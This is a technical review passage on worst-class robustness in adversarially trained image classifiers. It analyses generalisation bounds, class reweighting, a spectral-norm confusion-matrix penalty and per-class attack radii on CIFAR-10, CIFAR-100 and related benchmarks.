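$\mathfrak R_{S_k}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible the networks are on the images of class $k$. It is computed by giving each image a random plus or minus sign, finding the network whose losses best match the signs (high for plus, low for minus), and averaging the quality of the match over many draws of the signs. The last term accounts for the randomness in which images are in the training set.

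The corresponding bound for the average risk is the same except that the last term has no $K$. A class has only $|S|/K$ images, so the uncertainty about its risk is $\sqrt K$ times larger. With $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term comes to:

| | Average over all classes | One class | All classes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (5,000 images per class) | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-100 (500 images per class) | 0.018 | 0.182 | 0.273 |

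The right-hand column is a correction. Li and Liu apply the bound to each class separately with probability $1-\delta$, then take the maximum. This requires all $K$ bounds to hold together, but the proof as printed ensures that only with probability $1-K\delta$. At these settings, that is 50% for CIFAR-10 and gives no guarantee for CIFAR-100. The usual fix is to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/K$.

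The complexity term is much larger. It also depends on the sample of a single class, so for most simple models it grows by a factor of about $\sqrt K$. For large neural networks it is worse. According to *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks can memorise attacked images even when the labels are random. If some network can produce a loss of 1 on any chosen set of images and 0 on the rest, the Rademacher complexity is 1/2 and the term $2B\,\mathfrak R_{S_k}$ equals 1, so the bound permits any loss.

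Li and Liu also prove a version for linear classifiers, which replaces the worst class's training error with the sum of all classes' error rates. For ten classes with an average error of 50%, that sum is 5, which is also above the largest possible error rate of 1.

They remark that these bounds hold only for a method that minimises the worst-class risk, as WAT does, and not for earlier methods. This is a mistake, because the inequality holds for every network in $\mathcal F$ at the same time, however it was trained. WAT can, however, make the first term on the right smaller.

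Even a tight bound of this form would not identify the class with the highest risk on new data, because the maximum on each side can belong to a different class. For example, deer could have the highest risk in training and cat the highest on new data. Two classes are sure to keep their order only if their training risks differ by more than twice the largest deviation. With a deviation of 0.058 and no complexity term, this is about 12 percentage points, more than the gap between many CIFAR-10 classes.

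### Held-out images as a remedy

A bound based on a validation set needs no complexity term, because the network cannot have fitted images it never trained on. Only sampling error remains. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. With 300 held-out images for each of ten classes, it guarantees with 95% probability that no class's true error is more than 9.4 points above its measured error. This bound is loose but still informative. It assumes that the held-out images had no influence on the network. In FRL and WAT they have some, because the developer uses them to set the class weights, and in WAT also to choose the final network. This influence is probably small, because it passes through only a few numbers per epoch.

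The typical error is smaller than the guaranteed limit. For a class with a true robust accuracy of 30%, an estimate from 300 validation images has a standard error of 2.6 points. The difference between two such classes has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a validation set puts two classes that are four points apart in the wrong order about one time in seven. Measuring the same classes on 4,700 training images each would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points per class, but differences between the classes' gaps from training to test robustness would add a systematic error. Training images therefore rank classes more reliably as long as these differences stay below about three points, and held-out images are more reliable once the network has begun to memorise its training data. Halving the validation set's standard error takes four times as many images, or 1,200 per class, which is almost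 a quarter of CIFAR-10's training data.

The noise also carries over from epoch to epoch, because WAT adds up the losses on the same 300 images throughout training. If those images happen to be a little harder than typical ones, the class gets too much weight the whole time. Suppose the losses of the cat images have a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 300 losses is then typically off by about 0.06. With $\eta=0.1$, this error alone multiplies or divides the cat class's weight by about 1.8 after 100 epochs.

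On CIFAR-100, a validation set can hardly measure each class's robust accuracy reliably. Li and Liu hold out 30 of the 500 training images per class, so the estimate for a class with 30% accuracy has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. If all 100 classes had a true robust accuracy of 25%, the worst would on average classify only about two of its 30 validation images correctly, or 7%, and a scheme that looks for weak classes would wrongly identify many.

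Holding out images also leaves fewer for training, and the weak classes lose as many as the strong ones. A developer can train a second network on all the images, using the class weights from the first run, but this doubles the training compute. Those weights might not suit the second network, because the ranking of classes by robustness changes during training and differs between runs.

A validation set only improves the choice of which classes to upweight. The network still learns from the training images, so if it has memorised the training images of cats, giving them more weight will not make new cats easier to classify. WAT would keep raising the weight for as long as the validation loss on cats stays high, even though the network already fits the images being weighted.

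It is hard to tell from the published comparisons whether held-out errors lead to better weights in practice. Xu and colleagues compare FRL, using class weights only, with a baseline that gives extra weight to the class with the highest robust error on the training data. The table gives the worst-class and average robust error under PGD, in per cent, on a PreAct-ResNet18.

| Method | Source of the weights | CIFAR-10, worst / average | SVHN, worst / average |
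|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | none | 82.7 / 56.4 | 73.7 / 46.4 |
| Baseline reweighting | training errors | 80.1 / 58.2 | 72.1 / 48.2 |
| FRL, weights only, tolerance 5% | validation errors | 73.3 / 57.6 | 69.7 / 46.1 |

FRL is better on both datasets and both measures, by 6.8 points in the worst class on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on SVHN. The SVHN difference is small enough to be partly chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the errors come from, because the baseline raises the weight of one class at a time, while FRL can raise several at once and weights standard and boundary error separately. Most of FRL's advantage on CIFAR-10 is in the worst standard error, which is 22.5% against 28.3% for the baseline. The baseline has a slightly lower worst boundary error, 53.7% against 54.2%.

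The comparison between FAAL and WAT suggests the opposite. FAAL sets its class weights using training batches, and WAT uses held-out images, yet FAAL's worst class on CIFAR-10 was three points more robust than WAT's. These methods differ in even more ways. Running WAT twice with the same number of training images, once with weights from training losses and once with weights from validation losses, would isolate the effect of that choice. Li and Liu don't report this experiment.

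## Can worst-class robustness be bounded and improved without explicit class weights?

Jin and colleagues looked for an alternative to reweighting because training errors may misidentify the worst class and because, in their view, reweighting schemes lack a rigorous theoretical basis. They derived an upper bound on the worst class's robust error on new images and used it to design a penalty that is added to the training loss. The penalty raises worst-class accuracy about as much as the best reweighting schemes do, and it keeps more average accuracy. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for a real network. The penalty is also a form of reweighting, which acts on pairs of classes, such as cats that the network labels as dogs.

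### Worst-class error as a matrix norm

In the robust confusion matrix $C$, the entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$'s images that the network labels $i$ under attack. The diagonal is zero. Here is an invented example for cat, dog and car, in that order:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.3 & 0.05\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.05\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Under attack, this network labels half of the cats as dogs and a tenth of them as cars. Each column of $C$ adds up to the robust error of its class, which is 0.6 for cats, 0.4 for dogs and 0.1 for cars. The worst-class robust error is therefore the largest column sum, $\|C\|_1$.

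The bound works with another measure of size, the spectral norm $\|C\|_2$, which is about 0.51 here. For any confusion matrix,

$$\|C\|_1 \le \nu\,\|C\|_2$$

where $\nu$ depends on the matrix and is at most $\sqrt K$ for $K$ classes. In the example the two sides are equal at $\nu=1.17$. To find out how large $\nu$ usually is, Jin and colleagues generated a million random matrices for ten classes. The average was 1.06 and the maximum 1.16. In a companion paper, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, repeated the simulation with up to 100 classes and found values even closer to 1.

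Random matrices are a poor model of an adversarially trained network. Each column sum adds many random numbers, so the sums come out similar, and more so as the number of classes grows. The simulated networks are thus about equally robust on every class, unlike real networks. Suppose instead that one class of ten has a robust error of 0.9, spread evenly over the other nine labels, and that the network makes no other errors. The column sum is 0.9, but the spectral norm is only 0.3, so $\nu=3$. This is the largest possible value for ten classes, because the zero on the diagonal lowers the limit from $\sqrt{10}$ to $\sqrt 9$.

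Real networks lie between these cases. The spectral norm is never smaller than the average robust error, so a network's $\nu$ is at most its worst-class error divided by its average error. For the WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, before any fine-tuning, these errors are 76.8% and 47.5% under AutoAttack, so $\nu$ is at most 1.62. But a guarantee for new data needs a $\nu$ that holds for the confusion matrix on that data, which nobody knows in advance, so the only safe value is 3.

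### The bound and its proof

The bound is PAC-Bayesian ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a randomised classifier, which draws its parameters from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. $Q$ may depend on the training data, but the bound also uses a prior distribution $P$ that must not. With high probability over the choice of training data, the classifier's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most an amount that grows with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far training has moved the parameter distribution from the prior.

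In 2012, Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola proved a version for confusion matrices. If the smallest class has $m_{\min}$ training images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|C_{\text{train}}^Q-C_{\text{new}}^Q\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{8K}{m_{\min}-8K}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m_{\min}}{4\delta}\Big]}$$

Jin and colleagues extend this result to a single, fixed network under attack. Their Proposition 3.1 covers a plain feedforward network with $n$ layers of $h$ units, ReLU activations and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$. The attacker may move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

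$$\|C_{\text{new}}\|_1\le\nu\,\|C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2K}{(m_{\min}-8K)\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi+\ln\frac{n\,m_{\min}}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

$$\Phi=(B+\epsilon)^2\,n^2h\ln(nh)\,\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2^2\,\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}$$

Here $B$ is the largest Euclidean norm of an image, and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The training matrix $C_{\text{train},\gamma}$ also counts a correctly classified image as an error if the true class wins by less than the margin $\gamma$. The left side is the worst-class robust error on new data. The right side has a spectral term, which depends on the network's errors on attacked training images, and a weight-norm term.

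The proof has four steps:

1. **From a randomised classifier to a fixed one.** Let $Q$ be the trained network plus random noise in its parameters, and keep only noise that changes every output by less than $\gamma/4$. If the fixed network misclassifies an image, the noisy network either misclassifies it too or gets it right by less than $\gamma/2$. The errors of the fixed network are therefore at most the noisy network's errors with a margin of $\gamma/2$. The theorem of 2012 carries these over to the training data, where they are at most the fixed network's errors with a margin of $\gamma$. Raising an entry of a non-negative matrix never lowers its spectral norm, so the inequalities between entries become inequalities between norms.
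2. **From KL divergence to weight norms.** A 2017 result by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro limits how much parameter noise can change the output of a ReLU network. Jin and colleagues choose the most noise that respects the $\gamma/4$ limit. More noise makes $Q$ overlap more with the prior and so lowers the KL divergence.
3. **From clean images to attacked ones.** Xiao, Sun and Luo showed in 2023 that if a change in the parameters alters a network's margin on an image in proportion to the image's norm, the same holds for the worst margin under attack, with $\epsilon$ added to the norm. This replaces $B$ by $B+\epsilon$.
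4. **From the spectral norm to the worst class.** Multiplying by $\nu$ gives the largest column sum.

The first step has a gap. In the margin matrix, each error is counted under the wrong class with the highest output. Suppose the network gives an attacked cat the outputs 5.0 for dog, 4.9 for deer and 3.0 for cat. A little noise can put deer ahead of dog, which moves the error from the dog entry to the deer entry. The inequality must hold for every entry, so it fails here for dog. It still holds for the column sums, but the spectral norm depends on the individual entries.

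The same ingredients give a simpler bound that avoids the gap. Because column sums obey the triangle inequality, the worst-class error on new data is at most the worst-class training error (with margin $\gamma$) plus $\sqrt{K-1}$ times the difference that the 2012 theorem controls. With the safe value $\nu=\sqrt{K-1}$, this bound is never looser than Proposition 3.1. The theory therefore gives no reason to reduce the spectral norm rather than the worst class's training error, which reweighting schemes such as FAAL already target.

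### What the bound gives on CIFAR-10

The weight-norm term is defined only if the smallest class has more than $8K$ images, where $K$ is the number of classes. CIFAR-10 meets this condition, with 5,000 images per class and a threshold of 80. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class and a threshold of 800, so the expression under the root is negative and there is no bound. Tiny-ImageNet also has no bound, since it has 500 images per class and a threshold of 1,600.

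The constants in the appendix allow a rough calculation for CIFAR-10. Before the weight norms come in, the proof gives

$$\|C_{\text{new}}\|_2\le\|C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2+4\sqrt{\frac{K}{m_{\min}-8K}\Big[\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{3m_{\min}}{4\delta}\Big]}$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and a KL divergence of zero, which would mean that training had not moved the parameters, the added term is 0.60. The spectral norm on training data is at least the average training error. Jin and colleagues report that their PGD-trained PreAct-ResNet18 has 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on test images and 7.5 points more on training images, so its training error is about 45%. Even with $\nu=1$ and this impossibly low KL divergence, the bound is therefore at least 1.05, which does not rule out the network misclassifying every image of the worst class.

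With realistic weights the bound is larger by orders of magnitude. The added term is about 32,000 for a tiny network with two layers of 100 units if the weight matrices have spectral and Frobenius norms of 1, the images have a Euclidean norm of 30 (roughly that of a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1), and the margin is 1. No two outputs of this network can differ by more than about 42, and even a margin that large would leave the term at about 750.

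The attack radius hardly matters in the formula. The Euclidean radius that Jin and colleagues use, 128/255, raises $B+\epsilon$ only from 30 to 30.5. But in experiments, the gap between training and test robustness grows markedly with the radius. The formula can account for this only if the weight norms grow too.

A bound that is useless as a guarantee can still identify a quantity worth reducing. To support the framework, Jin and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of three PreAct-ResNet18 networks and recorded the largest noise variance that kept training accuracy within five points. This variance was 0.14 for PGD training, 0.17 for TRADES and 0.21 for their own method, and the networks' worst-class test accuracies ranked in the same order. Three networks are little evidence, and the test measures noise tolerance, not the spectral norm. The paper doesn't report the trained networks'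 spectral norms, so it can't show whether the penalty lowered them or whether a lower norm goes with higher worst-class accuracy.

### How the penalty works

Gradient descent can't reduce $\|C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2$ directly because the matrix entries are based on error counts, which don't change smoothly with the parameters. Jin and colleagues split the gradient into the derivative of the norm with respect to each matrix entry and the derivative of each entry with respect to the parameters.

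The first part is easy to compute with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives unit vectors $u$ and $v$ such that $\|C\|_2=u^\top Cv$. A small change in an entry $C_{ij}$ changes the norm by about $u_iv_j$ times as much. Because all entries of $C$ are non-negative, $u$ and $v$ can be chosen non-negative too.

For the second part, they replace the count with a smooth loss, the average over the misclassified images in each cell:

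$$\mathcal L_{ij}=\frac1{m_j}\sum_{(x',y)\in S_{ij}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')+\gamma(\mathbf 1-\mathbf y)\,\big\|\,\mathbf y\big)$$

$S_{ij}$ contains the attacked training images of class $j$ that the network labels $i$, or would label $i$ if its margin were $\gamma$ smaller. $m_j$ is the number of training images in class $j$, and $\mathbf y$ is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Because $\gamma$ is added to the outputs of the wrong classes, the loss is low only when the true class's output exceeds the others by more than $\gamma$. In the printed order, this KL divergence is infinite whenever the network gives any probability to a wrong class. In the reverse order it is the ordinary cross-entropy, which the code presumably computes.

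Training then works as follows:

1. At the start of an epoch, attack every training image, fill in the confusion matrix, compute its SVD and store the products $u_iv_j$.
2. For each batch, compute the usual adversarial training loss.
3. For every image of class $j$ that the network labels $i$, add $\alpha\,u_iv_j$ times the smooth loss.
4. Update the parameters on the total.

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and its default is 0.3. Jin and colleagues report results for $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

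### A reweighting of class pairs

Step 3 multiplies an image's loss by a number that depends on its true class and the class the network confuses it with. The pseudocode in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization* does this by adding a second loss, multiplied by the matching entry of $uv^\top$, to each image's loss. The method uses one weight per pair of classes instead of one per class, and like FAAL, it computes the weights from training images.

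For the example matrix, $u=(0.05, 0.98, 0.21)$ and $v=(0.99, 0.07, 0.10)$. The products are:

| True class | Label under attack | Share of the true class | Weight $u_iv_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 50% | 0.970 |
| Cat | Car | 10% | 0.206 |
| Dog | Cat | 30% | 0.004 |
| Dog | Car | 10% | 0.015 |
| Car | Dog | 5% | 0.098 |
| Car | Cat | 5% | 0.005 |

A cat that the network mistakes for a dog gets more than 200 times the extra weight of a dog mistaken for a cat. Dogs mistaken for cats get the smallest weight, even though they are the second most common error in the matrix. Even cars mistaken for dogs get more weight than those dogs, because they share a wrong label with the misclassified cats.

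Adding up the weights within a class gives a simple result. The extra weight on class $j$ is its error rates multiplied by the pair weights:

$$\alpha\sum_i C_{ij}\,u_iv_j=\alpha\,\|C\|_2\,v_j^2$$

The squares of $v$ sum to 1, so $v_j^2$ is class $j$'s share of the penalty. In the example the cats' share is 98.5%. If all classes have the same number of images, the total weight of class $j$, including the ordinary loss, is

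$$w_j=\frac{1/K+\alpha\|C\|_2v_j^2}{1+\alpha\|C\|_2}$$

With ten classes, $\alpha=0.3$ and a spectral norm of 0.5, one class can have at most 22% of the weight, less than the limits of 57% in FAAL and 26% in CODAT (at its setting for ResNet-18). The comparison is rough because the penalty puts all its extra weight on misclassified images, which already have the largest losses.

The weights change with the errors. If training cuts the share of cats mistaken for dogs from 50% to 28%, the weight on that pair falls from 0.97 to 0.24, and the weight on dogs mistaken for cats jumps from 0.004 to 0.65. Dogs are then the least robust class, with a robust error of 40% against 38% for cats, so the shift makes sense. But it is abrupt, and the method recomputes the matrix's SVD only once per epoch, so two similar classes could alternate in getting most of the extra weight.

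The penalty doesn't always give the most weight to the class with the highest error, because the spectral norm is more sensitive to concentrated errors than to scattered ones. For example, if a ten-class network under attack labels 60% of cats as dogs and misclassifies 75% of birds, with the bird errors spread evenly over the other nine labels and no errors in the other eight classes, then cats get 97% of the extra weight. Birds, the weakest class, get 3%. This may rarely matter on CIFAR-10, where the weakest classes mostly lose accuracy to similar classes, but it could matter for a class that doesn't closely resemble any other.

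Jin and colleagues don't test whether the pair weights are better than class weights. A developer could check by giving all errors of a class the same extra weight while keeping the class total unchanged. A second control would set every pair weight to the same value, to see whether the penalty helps without any weighting by class. It could help when the base method is TRADES, because the penalty adds a loss on attacked images that depends on the true label, and TRADES has no such loss.

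### Results against FAAL

The next table compares the penalty with FAAL, its closest competitor, on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The baseline is TRADES in the first row, PGD training in the second, and the network before two epochs of fine-tuning in the last two. The FAAL column shows the FAAL version with the highest worst-class accuracy.

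| Setting | Baseline | FAAL | Penalty, $\gamma=0$ | Penalty, $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 from scratch, radius 8/255 | 49.05 / 20.7 | 49.10 / 33.7 | 49.92 / 33.8 | 49.73 / 34.9 |
| The same, Euclidean radius 128/255 | 67.99 / 42.6 | 64.25 / 46.4 | 69.51 / 47.5 | 69.32 / 48.4 |
| WRN-34-10 from TRADES, fine-tuned | 52.51 / 23.2 | 52.45 / 35.4 | 53.46 / 36.3 | 53.38 / 35.6 |
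| WRN-34-10 from TRADES-AWP, fine-tuned | 56.18 / 25.8 | 53.93 / 37.0 | 54.65 / 37.0 | 54.49 / 37.6 |

At radius 8/255, the worst-class gains over the baselines are 11 to 14 points, far more than sampling error can explain. The gain of 5 to 6 points in the second row is also probably real. The penalty's worst-class lead over FAAL is only 0 to 2 points, or up to 20 of 1,000 test images. A single worst-class score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and reporting two values of $\gamma$ gives the penalty two chances to lead. On this evidence, the two methods are equally good for the worst class.

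The lead in average accuracy is better supported, at 0.5 to 1 point at radius 8/255 and more than 5 points in the Euclidean setting. Average accuracy is measured on 10,000 images, and Jin and colleagues' three variants of fine-tuning from the TRADES network reached 53.3%, 53.4% and 53.5%, all above FAAL's 52.5%. They have no control run that fine-tunes the same network with $\alpha=0$, so some of the advantage could come from the learning rate or other settings.

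Fine-tuning from TRADES improved the weakest class with very little loss to the others. The average rose by 0.95 points, or 9.5 points summed over ten classes, while the weakest class gained at least 13.1. The other nine classes therefore lost at least 3.6 points in total, an average of 0.4 each. Accuracy on the strongest class rose from 77.1% to 78.5%. Fine-tuning from TRADES-AWP instead lowered the average by 1.5 points.

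On CIFAR-100, the PreAct-ResNet18 trained from scratch reached a worst-class robust accuracy of 3% with $\gamma=0$ and 4% with $\gamma=0.1$, against 3% for FAAL and 1% for TRADES. Each class has only 100 test images, so the best setting beats FAAL by one image. The gain in average accuracy under AutoAttack is clearer, at 25.2% with $\gamma=0$ against 23.6% for TRADES. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* avoids the small-sample problem by reporting the weakest 10% of classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which on CIFAR-100 covers 1,000 images.

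### Sensitivity, overfitting and time

To choose the strength of the penalty, Jin and colleagues trained the PreAct-ResNet18 with five values of $\alpha$ at $\gamma=0$:

| $\alpha$ | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.38 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 49.02 | 21.5 |
| 0.2 | 49.76 | 24.4 |
| 0.3 | 49.92 | 33.8 |
| 0.4 | 49.13 | 30.1 |

Worst-class accuracy jumps by 9.4 points when $\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The formula for $w_j$ wouldn't predict such a jump, because with a spectral norm of 0.5 the largest possible weight of one class rises only from 18% to 22%. Variation between training runs may explain it, and the run at 0.2 may have been unusually poor. The result at 0.3 doesn't look like luck, because Jin and colleagues also trained networks at $\alpha=0.3$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.4, and all five finished between 33.2% and 34.9% in the worst class. They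 chose 0.3 from this comparison and mention no validation set, so if the figures come from test images, as the tables suggest, the choice somewhat favours their method.

The paper describes the method as an extension of TRADES, so the first row, with $\alpha=0$, should reproduce TRADES's worst-class robustness of 20.7%. Puzzlingly, the figures in that row match PGD training to the last digit. If the starting point was really TRADES, a penalty of 0.1 raises worst-class robustness by less than one point, and nearly all of the improvement comes at 0.3.

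Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.4 lowered average robustness from 49.9% to 47.7%. Worst-class robustness peaked at $\gamma = 0.1$, but it varied by only 1.7 points over the whole range, which could be noise. Jin and colleagues attribute the early rise to a larger margin shrinking the weight-norm term in their bound. Given the size of that term, it is simpler to think of $\gamma$ as requiring a safer margin, which helps up to a point and then makes training harder.

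Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty neither causes nor cures robust overfitting. Over 200 epochs, TRADES has much the same training and test accuracy curves under ten-step PGD with and without the penalty. Overfitting matters for the pair weights because a network that memorises its training images makes fewer errors on them. The error entries in the confusion matrix then shrink, which reduces the total extra weight $\alpha\|C\|_2$, and the remaining errors may be a poor guide to errors on new images.

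Attacking the whole training set to fill in the matrix makes each epoch longer. On a WRN-34-10, an epoch took 997 seconds with the penalty and 664 with TRADES. Reusing the previous epoch's attacked images cut this to 705 seconds and hardly changed the result (53.3% average and 36.1% worst class).

Jin and colleagues also tried computing a new matrix for every batch, which took 1,089 seconds and gave 53.4% and 36.1%. A batch of 128 images, the size they use for training from scratch, contains about 60 errors spread over 90 cells, so most cells would have at most one error. If such a noisy matrix works as well as one from the full training set, the exact pair weights probably don't matter much.

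### Networks trained with generated data

On CIFAR-10, extra training images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, can make the worst class about as robust as class weights do. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned networks that Pang and colleagues (2022) and Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) had trained on one million or 50 million generated images. The fine-tuning used the penalty and ran for two epochs on generated images. The table gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack.

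| Network and data | Attack radius | Before | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 1 million | 8/255 per pixel value | 61.04 / 33.8 | 61.06 / 36.3 | 60.53 / 37.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, 1 million | 8/255 per pixel value | 63.34 / 35.1 | 62.98 / 38.6 | 62.74 / 39.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 50 million | 128/255 Euclidean | 83.63 / 64.5 | 83.60 / 66.9 | 83.21 / 67.8 |
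| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, 50 million | 128/255 Euclidean | 84.86 / 67.0 | 85.06 / 68.8 | 84.20 / 69.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10, 50 million | 8/255 per pixel value | 31.30 / 0 | 31.34 / 2 | 31.06 / 4 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst class gained between 1.8 and 4.2 points, and the average fell by at most 0.7. Each of the smaller gains could be chance, but the worst class improved in all eight results across four networks, which is hard to explain by sampling error. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class, the gain is one or two images.

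These gains are much smaller than the 11 to 14 points on networks trained without extra data, so the penalty and the generated images seem to fix some of the same errors. With both, the larger network's worst class at radius 8/255 is still 23 points below the network's average of 62.7%.

Much of the improvement also appears on clean images. With $\gamma=0.1$, worst-class clean accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.5% for the smaller network at radius 8/255 and from 75.4% to 80.2% for the larger one. If the weakest class is the same with and without an attack, most of the robust gain comes from lower standard error rather than lower boundary error. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used class weights alone.

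### The penalty on smoothed and long-tailed classifiers

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization* applies the penalty to randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times and returns the most frequent label. The label frequencies give a certified radius within which no attack can change that label. Fine-tuning ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 with the penalty gave higher worst-class certified accuracy than FRL, WAT and FAAL in most settings. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a certified radius of 0.25, worst-class certified accuracy was 42%, compared with 36% for FAAL and 32% before fine-tuning. Average certified accuracy stayed at 60%.

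The test set had only 50 images per class, so these percentages correspond to 21, 18 and 16 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers measured the original network's weakest class before and after fine-tuning. That class's accuracy at radius zero rose from 26% to 32%, but a different class could have been the weakest after fine-tuning.

The paper mistakenly calls the spectral norm of the confusion matrix its "largest eigenvalue". If half of the cats are misclassified as dogs and there are no other errors, all eigenvalues are zero but the spectral norm is 0.5. The formula $u_iv_j$ is correct for the spectral norm.

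*Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary training on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Its version, CAR, uses a smooth confusion matrix that gradients can pass through directly, and averages the matrix over successive batches. It also multiplies each column by $\lambda_j=(p_j+r_0)^{-1/2}$, where $p_j$ is the class's share of the training images. This is an explicit class weight, but at $r_0=0.2$, the best value in the paper's comparison, it varies by only about 3% between the rarest and most common classes of ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet.

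Removing $\lambda$ lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 57.5% to 54.4%. But $\lambda$ is about 2.2 for every class, so removing it also cuts the whole penalty by more than half, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Their results show how little one can learn about the worst class from a training confusion matrix. The table gives worst-class accuracy (%) on ImageNet-LT for a vision transformer trained from scratch. LOS is the strongest earlier method in their comparison, and ConCutMix creates extra training images by combining existing ones.

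| Method | Worst class, training | Worst class, test |
|---|---|---|
| LOS | 93.7 | 10 |
| CAR | 94.2 | 18 |
| CAR with ConCutMix | 94.9 | 22 |

With CAR, the network correctly classifies at least 94% of the training images in every class but only 18% of the test images in its worst class, so nearly all of the worst-class test error is missing from the training matrix. The paper's bound has the same form as Proposition 3.1 and can't account for this gap either. Because ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes, the theorem would need more than 8,000 images in the smallest one, but classes in the "tail" group have fewer than 20.

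CAR still does better on test images than the methods it replaces, classifying nine of 50 images correctly in the worst class, compared with five for LOS. It also raises average accuracy on the rare classes from 32.7% to 35.8%, but lowers it on the common ones from 70.8% to 67.0%. These averages are more reliable than the worst-class scores because they cover many classes. Both follow-up papers share authors with the original, so neither is an independent replication of the gains on adversarially trained networks.

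## What has been changed instead of the class weight?

Unlike the spectral penalty, other methods change the attack or the labels used in adversarial training. Some let the attacker move the images of certain classes further than those of others, some choose which wrong class the attack aims for, and some soften the labels. Most of these methods still measure every class during training and treat the weak ones differently, so they depend on the same class statistics as reweighting. Several also keep a class weight, and in the two papers that tested the parts separately, the weight helped the worst class more than the new part did.

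### A different radius for each class

FRL's other remedy, which Xu and colleagues call Remargin, trains weak classes against stronger attacks. After every round it updates the training radius $\epsilon_i$ of class $i$:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i\,\exp\big(\alpha\,(\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f,i)-\tau_2)\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f,i)$ is the class's boundary error on the same 300 validation images that FRL uses for its weights. The test radius stays at 8/255 for every class. Because training with large perturbations lowers accuracy on clean images, no training radius may exceed 16/255.

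The printed rule for the radius compares a class's boundary error directly with the tolerance $\tau_2$, whereas FRL's rule for the weights subtracts the average boundary error first. Suppose the boundary errors stay at those of the PGD-trained network (47.9% for the cat, 28.2% for the car, 40.9% on average) for 40 rounds, with an update rate of 0.05 and a tolerance of 5%. Under the printed rule, the cat's radius reaches the cap of 16/255 and the car's grows to 12.7/255, so even the strongest class trains against a much stronger attack than it will face. With the average subtracted, the cat's radius ends at 8.3/255 and the car's at 5.6/255.

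The results fit the printed rule better. With larger radii alone, the average boundary error over all ten classes was 35.0%, compared with 41.6% for weights alone, and the average standard error was about one percentage point higher. Part of Remargin's effect is therefore probably the usual effect of training nearly every class against a stronger attack.

CFA, which Wei and colleagues published in 2023, moves the radius in the opposite direction. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, adopt its rule for their own method:

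$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda + r_k)\,\epsilon$$

Here $r_k$ is the robust accuracy of class $k$ on the training images and $\lambda$ is 0.5. At a nominal radius of 8/255, a class with 20% robust accuracy gets a radius of 5.6/255 and a class with 60% gets 8.8/255. CFA therefore gives the cat class a smaller radius than the car class, whereas FRL gives it a larger one. Both methods improve the worst class.

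There is a reasonable argument for each direction. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate CIFAR-10's birds from its cats, using different radii for the two classes, and tested them all at the same radius. The class with the larger training radius did better, both with and without an attack, because the larger radius pushes the decision boundary away from that class. The argument for CFA's direction is that a network may be unable to fit a weak class at the full radius, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which excessive perturbations lowered performance.

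A larger training radius has only a small effect in the two-class example with one input, where the easy class is centred on −2 and the hard class on +2. Doubling the hard class's radius from 0.5 to 1 moves the threshold from −0.08 to −0.18, which lowers the hard class's robust error from 21.5% to 20.0% and raises the easy class's from 7.8% to 9.4%. Doubling the hard class's weight instead lowered its error to 15.9%.

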